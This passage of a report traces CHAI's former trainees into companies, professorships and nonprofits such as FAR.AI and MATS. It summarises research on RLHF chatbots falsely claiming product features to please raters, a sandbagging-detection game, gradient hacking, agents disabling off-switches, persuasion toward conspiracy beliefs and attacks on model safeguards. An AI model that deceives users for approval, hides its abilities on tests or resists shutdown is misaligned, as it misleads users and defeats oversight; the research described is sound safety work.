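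Justin Svegliato, now at Microsoft, worked at the center on making autonomous systems comply with ethical theories such as utilitarianism and Kantianism, and on helping them recover from unexpected events. There is no record of which team he works on at Microsoft.

Thanard Kurutach's roster entry is the least reliable and is almost certainly out of date. Abbeel and Russell advised his doctorate in robotics, on machines that learn models of the world and use them to plan, and he then joined Cruise. In December 2024, General Motors, which owned Cruise, announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business and fold Cruise's technical work into its own. Kurutach may have moved to General Motors or left altogether.

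Of the 11 former trainees who went to companies, only three have a named safety team on their record: Shah, Toyer and, until June 2026, Turner. Lauffer might be a fourth. Some of the others may well work on safety under a general title, but joining an AI company doesn't by itself show that they do.

### How researchers get in, and why they go

An internship can let a researcher and an institution try each other out before either commits to a longer job. Turner's summers at the center led to a fellowship there, which came just before his job at DeepMind. But an internship does not always lead to a job at the same place. Erdem Biyik was a research intern at Google for part of 2021, where he adapted his robot-teaching methods for use in recommender systems. He then became a postdoc at the center and later a professor.

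DeepMind's safety researchers also get to know possible recruits by mentoring people outside the company. Over roughly the year before February 2025, about ten members of the team supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced some 25 papers. Some of this mentoring ran through MATS, the training program where Daniel Filan works. Mentoring is a plausible route into the team, but there is no public count of how many of those 50 people later received job offers.

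In its 2025 hiring round, the team did not require research engineers to have a doctorate, and it would accept research scientists without one if they could show comparable skill. Applicants did not need to know the alignment literature in detail, but the team wanted people who understood why alignment matters and could reason about AI systems that nobody has built yet.

Shah's example of an interview question was whether an assistive agent would "gradient hack" if it learned how its own training worked. An agent gradient hacks when it behaves during training in a way that steers how the training changes it. The question has no agreed answer, and the team wanted to see how a candidate would handle the confusion. Someone from the center would have had a head start, because many of its students spent years thinking about assistive agents.

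Researchers at an AI company can do work that they could not do at a university. Outsiders can send questions to a company's best model and read its replies, but they usually cannot inspect or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Much interpretability research depends on that access, as does any safety method that reads a model's internal activity. University groups can do the same research on smaller or openly released models, but the results may not carry over to the companies' best models.

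Computing power is the other obvious attraction, but Shah's account of it is more mixed. He said in 2025 that none of the team's projects was short of it. The team needed people more, and he estimated that hiring a few percent more staff would help about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in computing. He also found that experiments took longer than during his doctorate and that the software libraries broke more often. Google's systems make very large experiments possible but small ones more cumbersome. A student at Berkeley may well be better off for quick tests on a tiny model, and the DeepMind team itself tried to use outside tools for the early stages of such projects.

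Companies can also spend more than most academic centers can. Shah was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, which helped fund CHAI, had spent more on technical AGI safety in total than Google had spent on this one team. His rough comparison left out Open Philanthropy's largest AI grants, which went to a policy institute and to OpenAI, and Google's spending on related work elsewhere in the company. Even so, it suggests that one company's safety budget could rival that of a major charitable funder of the field.

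Some of that money goes to salaries. Turner wrote that people who leave one top AI company for another "usually rack up a huge bonus", and he worried that Google could break up a coalition of senior employees by offering each of them $15 million (his hypothetical figure) to stay. Competition for famous researchers is weak evidence of what a new graduate earns, and none of this shows that pay drew any particular trainee to a company. When Turner left Google he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and in July 2026 he was working on AI safety independently, without a job.

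## Professorships

Five of the center's former trainees are professors: Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton, Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Erdem Biyik at the University of Southern California (USC) and Karthika Mohan at Oregon State. Only Hadfield-Menell works mainly on AI alignment. Fisac, Sadigh and Biyik work mainly on robots that operate around people, and Mohan on causal inference, the study of how to tell from data what causes what.

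### Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT

Hadfield-Menell earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at MIT before he went to Berkeley, where his research turned toward AI safety. His doctoral research was on machines that are uncertain whether they have the right objective, and it produced the first formal assistance game. The title of his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem*, borrows a term from economics. A principal hires an agent whose interests may differ from the principal's, and no contract between them can cover every case.

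He still thinks a complete specification of human values is unlikely and perhaps impossible, as he argued in AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a profile from a fellowship program that funds him. Russell makes the same objection to the standard model. According to the profile, a machine built only to finish a task would tend to disable its off-switch because somebody might press it by accident.

Hadfield-Menell joined MIT in 2021. MIT promoted him to associate professor without tenure on 1 July 2025, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* (2025). CHAI still listed him as an assistant professor more than a year later. He is not among the ten engineers in MIT AeroAstro's *The tenured engineers of 2026* (2026), so he probably does not have tenure yet.

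For most of this time, from 2020 to 2024, he was also CRO of Preamble AI, which sells AI safety as a service.

At MIT he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. Hadfield-Menell, in *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, his own page, describes three lines of work: examining the internals of AI systems, learning reliably from human feedback, and designing the institutions and multi-agent arrangements needed to oversee AI. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* page lists 31 papers from 2022 to 2025, which give a rough idea of the balance. Sorted by title:

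- 13 are about looking inside models, or attacking and testing them to find their weaknesses.
- Eight are about law, policy and the risks of particular products.
- Seven are about learning or modeling what people want.
- Three are about incentives and equilibria among several players.

None of the 31 papers' titles mentions a robot. Seven of the papers are not closely related to AI safety: two are on computing equilibria in games, two on copyright and the imitation of artists, and three on recommender systems. The other 24, about three quarters, are closer to safety. The share rises to 87% if recommender systems count as a safety problem, as they would for Russell.

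The balance is due in large part to one student, Stephen Casper, who is an author of 20 of the 31 papers, including all 13 on inspecting, attacking and testing models. Apart from Hadfield-Menell, the next most frequent co-authors are on six and five papers. Casper had worked with the center before he began his doctorate at MIT, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*, a list of advisers to an AI safety training program. He is not counted here as one of the center's trainees because CHAI does not list him as a former doctoral student or postdoc.

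Casper had also worked in Gabriel Kreiman's lab at Harvard, and Kreiman co-authored two of the 2022 papers on attacking models. The MIT group's largest line of research may therefore have come as much from Harvard as from Berkeley.

Much of that research concerns what outsiders need to judge an AI system. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than "black-box" access, in which outsiders can only question a model and see its answers. This is the access they usually have to a company's models. In 2025 they argued that testers can measure a model's capabilities more rigorously by tampering with the model as well as questioning it. Questions alone could miss a dangerous ability that a company has suppressed through training, but the ability might reappear after a small change to the model's internals.

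The group has also tried to make models harder to misuse through "latent adversarial training". In ordinary adversarial training, researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to resist them. In the latent version, they disturb the model's internal activity directly, so they don't have to find the harmful inputs first. One of the group's 2024 papers presents the method as a defense against failures that a model's developers did not foresee.

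Other students have stayed closer to the subject of Hadfield-Menell's doctorate. A 2024 paper covered inferring a person's goals from open-ended conversation, and one on "open-universe" assistance games followed in 2025. A 2022 paper proposed formal contracts between learning machines to remedy situations in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

### Fisac's laboratory at Princeton

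Fisac's doctorate was closer to control engineering than to AI alignment. Robohub's *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac* (2019), a podcast interview, names his advisers as Shankar Sastry, Claire Tomlin and Anca Dragan. He worked on drones and other robots that have to learn without breaking safety limits. The computation needed to check every situation a robot might get into becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows, a problem called the "curse of dimensionality". He addressed this partly by splitting some systems into smaller problems that a computer can solve separately.

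He also studied how a robot can move so that people watching can easily anticipate its movements, and how machines can avoid overconfidence by treating their own models as fallible. According to CHAI, he hoped that designing safe robots in the short term would help researchers understand the long-term problem of AI safety.

The center has published two dates for Fisac's arrival at Princeton, summer 2020 and July 2021. The earlier date is right. His Safe Robotics Lab gives August 2020, and one of his first doctoral students joined the lab that fall. Hadfield-Menell was due to start at MIT in July 2021, so Russell's report may have given both men that date. Before Princeton, Fisac was at Waymo from 2019 to 2020, according to Princeton CITP's *Jaime Fernández Fisac*.

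In May 2026 he was still an assistant professor. Fisac, in *Jaime Fernández Fisac*, his university page, lists three research areas:

- Robots that learn new skills or explore unknown places without causing accidents.
- Robots that share a space or a road with many people and machines, and stay safe even in rare situations.
- AI systems that anticipate and prevent harm to people in open-ended settings such as conversation.

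The first two are in robotics and take up most of the lab's time. Of the ten papers that the Safe Robotics Lab announced in its news between September 2023 and April 2026, nine are about robots or the mathematics of controlling them, and one is about chatbots. The lab has at least one other chatbot paper that it didn't announce there, so the real share of chatbot papers is a little higher. Nearly all of this research is about safety, mostly keeping machines from hitting people.

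The lab's team page lists one postdoc and six doctoral students. Three of those students have since defended their theses, and the page is missing some newer arrivals, so the lab probably has about six doctoral students and postdocs.

Fisac also has a stake in Vault Robotics, a start-up he founded with a former student in 2023. It is developing agile delivery robots that work alongside human drivers. The company draws on his robotics research and has no obvious connection to his work on chatbots.

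### Training a chatbot to please shoppers

The lab's chatbot research comes mainly from Kaiqu Liang, who started his doctorate at Princeton in 2022. This research is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claims that a particular television has it. The shopper is pleased and rates the conversation highly. They discover the mistake only when the television arrives, after the rating has already rewarded the false claim.

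Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a simulated shop to see how far this would go. Each scenario had three products with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the features, but the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers scored each purchase by what the shopper actually got:

- 0 if the shopper bought nothing.
- −1 if the product lacked what the shopper needed.
- Otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. Someone who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8.

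They trained Llama-2-7b, a small open model, on 10,000 comparisons between conversations. When ratings were given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the real score fell below zero, meaning that shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing.

The remedy was to have the rater judge the conversation only after seeing a second model's simulation of what happens after the purchase. The simulation does not rely on the chatbot's claims, so raising false hopes does not improve the chatbot's rating. With this "hindsight" feedback, satisfaction and the real score rose together, and the real score ended above zero. In a study, real users also made better purchases and were more satisfied.

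Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't exploit the errors by talking differently to the user. This does remove the incentive to mislead, but a bad simulation could still reward bad advice. It is fairly easy to simulate whether a television has a listed feature, and much harder to simulate how a medical treatment or career change will turn out. The lab reported in April 2026 that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted the paper.

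In July 2025 the lab examined the damage more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Machine Bullshit* borrows its term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to the truth. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The chatbot was told that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, was told that the product lacked it, or was given no information. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, another small open model, claimed that the product had the feature.

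| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training made the model answer yes almost regardless of the facts. The association between the model's knowledge and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1.

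The model might have become worse at identifying what was true, so the researchers also estimated its beliefs by asking it the same thing as a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave each answer. They concluded that it could mostly still identify the truth but had stopped reporting it.

Their "Bullshit Index" measures this gap as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims. An honest speaker and a consistent liar both score near 0, because what they say depends on the truth. Someone who pays no attention to the truth scores near 1. The index depends on an accurate estimate of belief, and a probability on a multiple-choice question may be a poor guide to what a model represents internally.

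The main reason for caution is that the "human" feedback in both studies came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the shoppers whose preferences trained the chatbot. The trained models were also small, and the training rewarded only immediate satisfaction. Companies combine many kinds of feedback, some of which penalize false claims, so their products may behave much better. But the effect is large, and a company that trained a shopping assistant mainly on ratings given at the end of each chat would have good reason to check for it.

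### Stanford, USC and Oregon State

Sadigh works on robots that interact safely with people and adapt to them, combining machine learning with control theory. CHAI listed her as an assistant professor in September 2026. That listing could well be out of date, since she finished her doctorate in 2017 and CHAI has missed Hadfield-Menell's promotion.

Biyik earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2022 under Sadigh. He then spent about a year as a postdoc at Berkeley, mentored by Russell and Dragan, and joined USC as an assistant professor in 2023. He studies active learning from human feedback, in which a robot picks the questions whose answers will teach it most. This matters for alignment because people have limited patience for teaching a machine what they want. He also does conventional robotics research on making groups of robots and other agents more efficient.

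Mohan's doctoral adviser at UCLA was Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation. CHAI lists her interests as causal inference, graphical models (diagrams of which variables depend on which) and AI safety. She serves on the editorial board of the *Journal of Causal Inference*. Safety is probably the smallest part of her work, and her four years at the center seem to have broadened the research she was already doing.

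CHAI mentions no current company post for any of the three.

More recent postdocs may have become professors without the center recording it. Its September 2026 roster still listed Paria Rashidinejad as a research fellow working with Russell, and listed no professorship for any of its seven fellows. This is weak evidence that none of them had become a professor, because the roster still listed Justin Svegliato at the center two years after he apparently left for Microsoft.

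Andrea Bajcsy, who is missing from CHAI's alumni list, could be a sixth professor. She was at Carnegie Mellon University by November 2023, when Fisac's students presented a paper written with her, but the lab's notice does not give her title.

### Students and their students

A professor can take on a new doctoral student every year or so and work with each for about five years, and some of those students will later supervise students of their own. Courses reach more people but influence each one less. Hadfield-Menell has taught a seminar on alignment and a course on AI and society at MIT, and added a module on ethics to a robotics class.

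Fisac and Hadfield-Menell had both started mentoring younger researchers at Berkeley. Steven Wang, for example, worked with Fisac and Dragan as an undergraduate on predicting how people will move. As an intern at the center, he worked with Hadfield-Menell on how a robot should interpret the reward function its designer gives it. He later became a research engineer there.

But a new professor's influence grows slowly. Fisac's first doctoral student defended almost four years after Fisac arrived, and by April 2026 three of his students had earned doctorates. The table lists everyone the lab has named as a graduate or former student.

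| Former student | Left the lab | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kai-Chieh Hsu | Doctorate, May 2024 | Research scientist, Nuro |
| Haimin Hu | Doctorate, August 2025 | Not announced by the lab |
| Zixu Zhang | Doctorate, April 2026 | Not announced by the lab |
| Ken Nakamura | Graduated, spring 2023 | Doctorate, Carnegie Mellon |
| Promise Ekpo | Master's, year not given | Doctorate, Cornell |
| Cedrick Argueta | Master's, spring 2022 | The Aerospace Corporation |
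| Jovana Kondic | Graduated, spring 2021 | Doctorate, MIT |
| Anoop Sonar | Graduated, spring 2021 | RoboTire, then a doctorate at MIT |
| Dennis Anthony | Master's, year not given | Not announced by the lab |

Hsu, the one doctoral graduate with a known job, went to the self-driving company Nuro. Fisac had also gone into driverless vehicles. On his website, Hsu described his thesis as a set of algorithms that keep learning robots safe without making them needlessly cautious, which suits Nuro's work. Four of the six younger students went on to doctorates at other universities. Kondic chose to study human-robot safety at MIT, and Ekpo had written her master's thesis on how AI agents become persuasive.

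It is harder to establish how large the second generation at MIT is or where its graduates work, because the Algorithmic Alignment Group's home page lists only Hadfield-Menell. Casper, the group's most prolific student, was still working on his doctorate in 2024.

Sadigh was the quickest to have a student become a professor. She finished at Berkeley in 2017, and her student Biyik was a professor six years later. But she overlapped with the center for only about a year, and Biyik already counts as one of its former postdocs, so counting him again as her student would overstate the center's influence.

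The professors have kept working with one another and with Berkeley. In 2023 Casper and Hadfield-Menell led a 32-author survey of the problems with RLHF. At least seven of the 32 had worked at or with the center: Casper, Hadfield-Menell, Sadigh, Biyik, Dragan, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Rachel Freedman, who was a doctoral student there.

Fisac is connected to the center through colleagues and funding. Tom Griffiths, who guided his work on assistance games at Berkeley and is now, like Fisac, at Princeton, co-wrote both of Liang's chatbot papers. *Machine Bullshit* also has two co-authors at Berkeley, including Dawn Song, an affiliate of the center. In November 2023 the Safe Robotics Lab thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for supporting its collaboration with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that also employs Russell's assistant at CHAI. Fisac was a program co-chair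 of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Russell chairs.

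## Nonprofits and start-ups

The center's recent doctoral students differ most from other AI graduates at Berkeley in their nonprofit work. Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks and Vael Gates have each started a nonprofit, while Lawrence Chan and Daniel Filan took jobs at nonprofits founded by others. Thomas Krendl Gilbert runs a company.

| Trainee | Organization | Role | Main activity | Latest evidence |
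|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | FAR.AI | Co-founder and chief executive | Research, events and support for other researchers | November 2026 |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Co-founder and director | Research and public advocacy | September 2026 |
| Vael Gates | Humans in Control | Founder, director until August 2026 | Political organizing | August 2026 |
| Lawrence Chan | METR | Employee | Testing AI models | September 2026 |
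| Daniel Filan | MATS | Employee | Training researchers | September 2026 |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Hortus AI | Chief executive | Not described by CHAI | September 2026 |

Counting people by their latest job misses some founders. Scott Emmons helped start FAR.AI before going to Google DeepMind, and Fisac co-founded Vault Robotics while he was a professor. Including those two, at least five of the 22 former trainees have founded an organization, or six if Gilbert started the company he runs. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Andrew Critch, the chief executive of Encultured AI, are not among the trainees.

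### How FAR.AI began

FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research. According to EA Forum's *Fund for Alignment Research (FAR)* (2022), Gleave announced it on 6 July 2022 and named four leaders: himself, Emmons, Ethan Perez and Claudia Shi. Gleave and Emmons were still doctoral students under Russell. Shi was a doctoral student at Columbia, and Perez had just finished his doctorate at New York University.

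Gleave wrote in a biography for the Foresight Institute that an Open Philanthropy fellowship had paid for his doctorate, and that he had worked at DeepMind with the safety researchers Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving.

The four founders had noticed that many academics and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them. They had also noticed that many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but could not find a first job in it. FAR would hire, train and manage engineers, and lend them to researchers free of charge.

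A doctoral student may have a good idea for an attack to test whether a Go program that beats every human has a hidden weakness, but lack the months of engineering needed to run it. FAR advertised for engineers to do this kind of work, on contracts of six to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour. Gleave's own research included such attacks.

A nearby organization, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), already hired people for university labs, mainly when a lab requested a specific person. FAR called its own service "a technical team as a service" and planned to prioritize the projects its leaders found most promising, which at first were mostly their own. It was also trying out collaborations with two professors, including Jacob Steinhardt, an affiliate of the center.

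By the end of 2023, FAR.AI was describing the gap more broadly. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it said it chose research that was too large for individual academics or independent researchers and did not serve companies' interests. The argument is plausible. Doctoral students need a thesis and leave after about five years, so a university lab will struggle to keep a team of engineers on one problem. Shah's priorities for his team at DeepMind also leave a good deal of research for others to do.

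The early money came from outside the center. Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for Perez to hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models. Good Ventures records a grant of the same size and purpose to a "Language Model Safety Fund" led by Perez, apparently FAR under an earlier name. A second grant, of $463,693 over 18 months, also paid for projects that Perez led. Open Philanthropy described it as following support from October 2021.

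Part of FAR probably existed nine months before its announced start, led by someone who had never trained at the center. In *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely*, an online discussion from FAR's early days, one contributor called FAR a group of researchers affiliated with CHAI and other labs. That is accurate, but it names the center first even though at least half of the project was someone else's.

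Of the four original leaders, only Gleave still runs FAR.AI. Emmons left for DeepMind, and in July 2026 FAR.AI listed Shi as an outside collaborator. The organization now names Gleave and Karl Berzins as co-founders. Berzins was not among the four leaders in the launch announcement, but he was running operations by 2023.

### Research, events and programs

FAR.AI pursues more lines of research than most AI safety groups, which concentrate on one or a few. The podcast host Nathan Labenz called this breadth "somewhat unusual" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*. FAR.AI aims to try many ideas quickly and put more people on those that do well. In 2023 it mainly studied whether AI systems hold up when someone tries to make them fail, how to learn what people want, and how to test models. Deception and persuasion have since become prominent subjects.

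One of FAR.AI's persuasion studies tested whether a chatbot is naturally better at spreading truth than falsehood. Among nearly 3,000 participants, OpenAI's GPT-4o was as effective at strengthening belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it, according to *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI's newsletter for the end of 2025. People's trust in AI rose more when the chatbot had argued for the conspiracy. Telling it to use only accurate information shifted the balance toward the truth. A company could easily add that instruction, but it would not stop someone who sets up a chatbot to mislead.

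Another project was a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. One team trained models to sandbag, and the other tried to identify them. The most promising method was to retrain a suspect model to answer correctly and see whether the missing ability appeared. FAR.AI concluded that researchers still need more reliable methods. Retraining also requires permission, so an outside tester who can only ask the model questions could not use this method. Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT reached a similar view about the access auditors need.

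FAR.AI holds events to bring more people into the field. Its best-known series, the Alignment Workshops, is aimed at machine learning researchers, many of whom do not work on safety. About 140 people attended the New Orleans workshop in December 2023, held just before NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, when many of those researchers were in town. Two years later, more than 300 attended the one in San Diego, and over 200 attended the one in London in March 2026, according to FAR.AI's *News* page. Attendance figures do not measure how many of these people changed what they work on.

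In 2025, FAR.AI also ran the first Technical Innovations for AI Policy conference in Washington with three policy organizations, RAND, CNAS and FAI, according to *FAR.AI 2025 Q2* (2025). More than 150 researchers and policymakers attended. FAR.AI held a workshop for journalists that November.

FAR.AI ran the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in 2023, in partnership with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. Russell was one of the four scientists who convened the meeting, which brought Chinese and Western researchers together. The dialogues continued under the Safe AI Forum, a project that FAR.AI housed until it became an independent nonprofit in 2025. Gleave is on the forum's board.

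FAR.AI's programs support people who mostly do not work for it:

- FAR.Labs is a shared office in Berkeley that opened in March 2023. By the end of that year it had about 40 members, including the staff of MATS, where Filan now works.
- A grant program pays academics and independent researchers, using $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI considers only researchers whom established experts nominate, because it has little time to evaluate applications.
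- A fellowship, planned for early 2026, offers three to six months of paid research with a possible route to a permanent job.

Nomination saves time, but it favors people the experts already know. The fellowship is probably better for newcomers without contacts, the people FAR first set out to help.

### From lending engineers to testing safeguards

FAR.AI has grown quickly. The table compares the number of full-time equivalents it reported in December 2023 with the number of people listed on its staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, in July 2026.

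| Staff | December 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 2 | 4 |
| Technical | 5 | 20 |
| Operations | 3 | 7 |
| Events and programs | Included in operations | 8 |
| Communications | 1.5 | 4 |
| Total | 11.5 | 43 |

Technical staff made up just under half of the total on both dates, so the events have not displaced the research. There are 20 technical staff, compared with 27 doctoral students and research fellows on the center's own roster.

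Funding grew even faster. In late 2023 FAR.AI had only enough money to add one or two technical staff comfortably. During 2025 it secured commitments of more than $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is over five times the Open Philanthropy grant CHAI opened with in 2016, but the comparison is rough because FAR.AI's commitments came from several funders and it has not said how many years they cover.

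Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still one of the main funders. The others include Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to start a technical governance team, which would develop ways to verify companies' claims about the safety of their models.

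FAR.AI also does much more for governments and companies than it used to. The European Commission hired it, with the nonprofits SaferAI and SecureBio as partners, to assess how advanced AI could increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The work supports the EU's AI Act. FAR.AI also tests OpenAI's models before their release, according to *Adam Gleave* (AI Frontiers). In July 2026 it launched a public ranking of leading models by how well their safeguards withstand attack.

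According to the newsletter, the change came because policymakers and developers had moved by 2025 from debating abstract, long-term risks to dealing with systems that could help people cause large-scale harm in the near term. FAR.AI says its job is to get safety research into use in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, a description from November 2026. Its own team develops an idea, outside researchers build on it through grants and events, and FAR.AI tests the best results on models close to the most advanced. It then presses companies and governments to adopt them.

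The public ranking is very different from lending engineers to doctoral students, but it still fits the gap that Gleave described. Companies have good reason to test their own safeguards but much less reason to publish a comparison they might lose.

The closer relationships make FAR.AI's independence harder to judge. It works for OpenAI and also ranks OpenAI's models against those of competitors. Gleave serves as an expert on the AI Act's scientific panel while his organization works under contract for the Commission. Few people can do this testing, so some overlap may be unavoidable, and none of this shows that FAR.AI has softened a result. But readers of the ranking should know which companies are also clients.

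### Vael Gates

Gates's doctorate was further from computer science than anyone else's in the nonprofit group. Gates built and tested computational models of how people collaborate. In one project, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan asked people to settle problems in which several parties wanted different things. They wanted to find out what most people consider fair, so that researchers could compare an AI system's decisions with that standard.

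Gates spent a postdoctoral year at Stanford interviewing AI researchers about how they saw AI and its future, according to Stanford FSI's *Vael Gates*. Gates then founded Arkose, a nonprofit that supported machine learning researchers interested in safety, and later became head of content at FAR.AI, planning the programs for its events. Having asked many researchers what they thought about AI risk, Gates was well placed to decide what a workshop for them should cover.

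Gates has since left FAR.AI. Its July staff page does not list them, and by 12 August 2026 its profile *Vael Gates* described the job in the past tense. CHAI's roster still wrongly listed Gates as FAR.AI's head of community in September. The current posts given for Hendrycks, Chan, Filan and Gilbert come from the same roster, so they may also be out of date.

In January 2026 Gates founded Humans in Control, which organizes volunteers across party lines to press for safeguards on AI. The group says it was founded because Gates thought grassroots advocacy was an important gap. Paid staff train volunteers to recruit and lead their own teams, with a focus on states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries. The group wants the next president to act on AI safeguards in early 2029. Its longer-term goal is an international agreement that nobody will develop superintelligent AI without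 strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

Those goals are extremely ambitious for a new group. Humans in Control acknowledges that in-person organizing may grow too slowly for the 2028 election, and that people who worry about jobs or child safety may not want to campaign about losing control of AI. It has given presentations in several states but says it is too early to tell whether volunteers will stay and build teams that can work without close direction from staff.

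Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director on 10 August. His new organization says he has much more experience of building a grassroots group over several years. Gates agreed to keep supporting it while looking for a more suitable role, but had not found one as of August 2026.

### Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022 and was still its director in September 2026, according to CHAI. CAIS does research, but the public knows it mainly for a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that urged the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed the statement.

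Hendrycks seems to have worked mainly with the center's affiliates, not its principal investigators, so it would be misleading to present him as its most prominent graduate. His research also suggests some distance from the center. He measured how well models perform in situations unlike those they trained on, and how far their judgments agree with human values. Both subjects matter to the center, but neither depends on the assistance game. Berkeley clearly trained Hendrycks, but the center has no good claim to credit for CAIS. The center was part of his surroundings at Berkeley and may have made safety a more respectable subject for a student to choose, though this report does not quote him as saying so.

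FAR.AI and CAIS now sometimes work together. In 2026 they co-hosted a workshop on the technical foundations for verifying AI systems, from training to release.

### Lawrence Chan and Daniel Filan

Chan, whose advisers at Berkeley were Dragan and Russell, left for a job before earning his degree. He worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, on interpretability and on training models to withstand attacks. By January 2023 he was at METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests what AI models can do. CHAI listed him there as a member of technical staff in September 2026.

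It is unclear whether he finished the doctorate. The roster gives the year 2023 beside "PhD Student", but nothing shows that Berkeley awarded the degree. Before Berkeley, he applied machine learning to forecasting with the psychologist Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, which may also have influenced his work at METR.

Chan and Gleave help oversee each other's organizations. In July 2026 Chan was secretary of FAR.AI's board, which had three members, including Gleave. Gleave's own page, *Adam Gleave*, lists METR among the boards he sits on. Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director, is FAR.AI's only listed adviser. Such ties make it easier to share people and information, but they also mean that an organization's overseers may be old colleagues of the person who runs it.

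Filan works on training researchers, and his own research began before Berkeley. In 2016 he and three colleagues studied whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own code to give itself easier goals. A cleaning robot might change its goal from "clean the house" to "do nothing" and then succeed perfectly. They found that an agent will keep its goals if, and only if, it predicts the consequences of changing them and judges those consequences by its current goals. Such a robot would predict that the house would stay dirty and judge that a failure, because its current goal is to clean the house.

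Under Russell's supervision at the center, Filan turned to studying how trained models work. He also started AXRP, a podcast in which he interviews AI safety researchers about their work. By September 2026 CHAI listed him as a research manager at MATS, where he works on other people's projects. The podcast was good preparation, since he had to understand each guest's research well enough to question it.

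MATS is a nonprofit that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Its autumn 2026 fellowship was due to last ten weeks, with mentors from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and from nonprofits such as Redwood. MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. It was moving to three fellowships a year.

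A MATS fellowship is much shorter than a doctorate, so MATS can train far more people, but its fellows don't have years to develop a problem of their own. Filan may influence more new researchers there than he would have as a professor, though he will have less time with each.

### Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Hortus AI

Gilbert was chief executive of Hortus AI in September 2026, according to CHAI, which does not describe the company or say whether he founded it.

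His earlier work combined philosophy, sociology and political theory. His paper "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" argues for developing advanced AI democratically, so that the people it affects have a say in which preferences and norms it follows. One of its examples is driverless cars. A company could try to sell this as a service, perhaps by collecting a community's views before a developer trains a model. But customers could ignore the advice, and the company would have to find customers who want to share decisions. It is unclear whether Hortus AI has taken on these problems.

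### What a founder needs

A doctorate teaches people to judge which research is worth doing, and FAR needed that skill from the start because it promised to choose projects on their merits. A doctorate also gives a founder time to find colleagues. Gleave met at least one of his cofounders, Emmons, in Russell's small group of students, and an affiliate of the center was among the first professors to try FAR's service.

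Funders also get to know students. Open Philanthropy supported Gleave as a doctoral student and later became one of FAR.AI's largest donors. That record must have made him a safer choice than a stranger with the same proposal, although Perez had secured Open Philanthropy money for FAR without training at the center.

Finishing the degree first seems to matter less. Gleave and Emmons were both still students when they launched FAR. Gleave dates his doctorate to 2022 and CHAI lists him there until 2023, so he was running a new organization while finishing his degree or just after.

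A doctorate does little to prepare anyone for the rest of the job. FAR's launch announcement included an advertisement for an operations manager to handle recruitment, purchasing, finances and fundraising, help write grant proposals and read up on the regulations for nonprofits. It was hiring for this role before it had tested its own model. By July 2026 FAR.AI had seven people in operations, and Berzins had moved from chief operating officer to president. His successor as chief operating officer had already been replaced.

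Knowing what AI researchers think is useful for planning a workshop but not much help in managing volunteers across several states. Gates therefore handed the group over to someone who had done that before, only seven months after founding it.

Some founders may soon get more training than Gleave or Gates did. For its autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS added a track for founding organizations and building the field, alongside its usual places for researchers.

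## Professors who moved to industry

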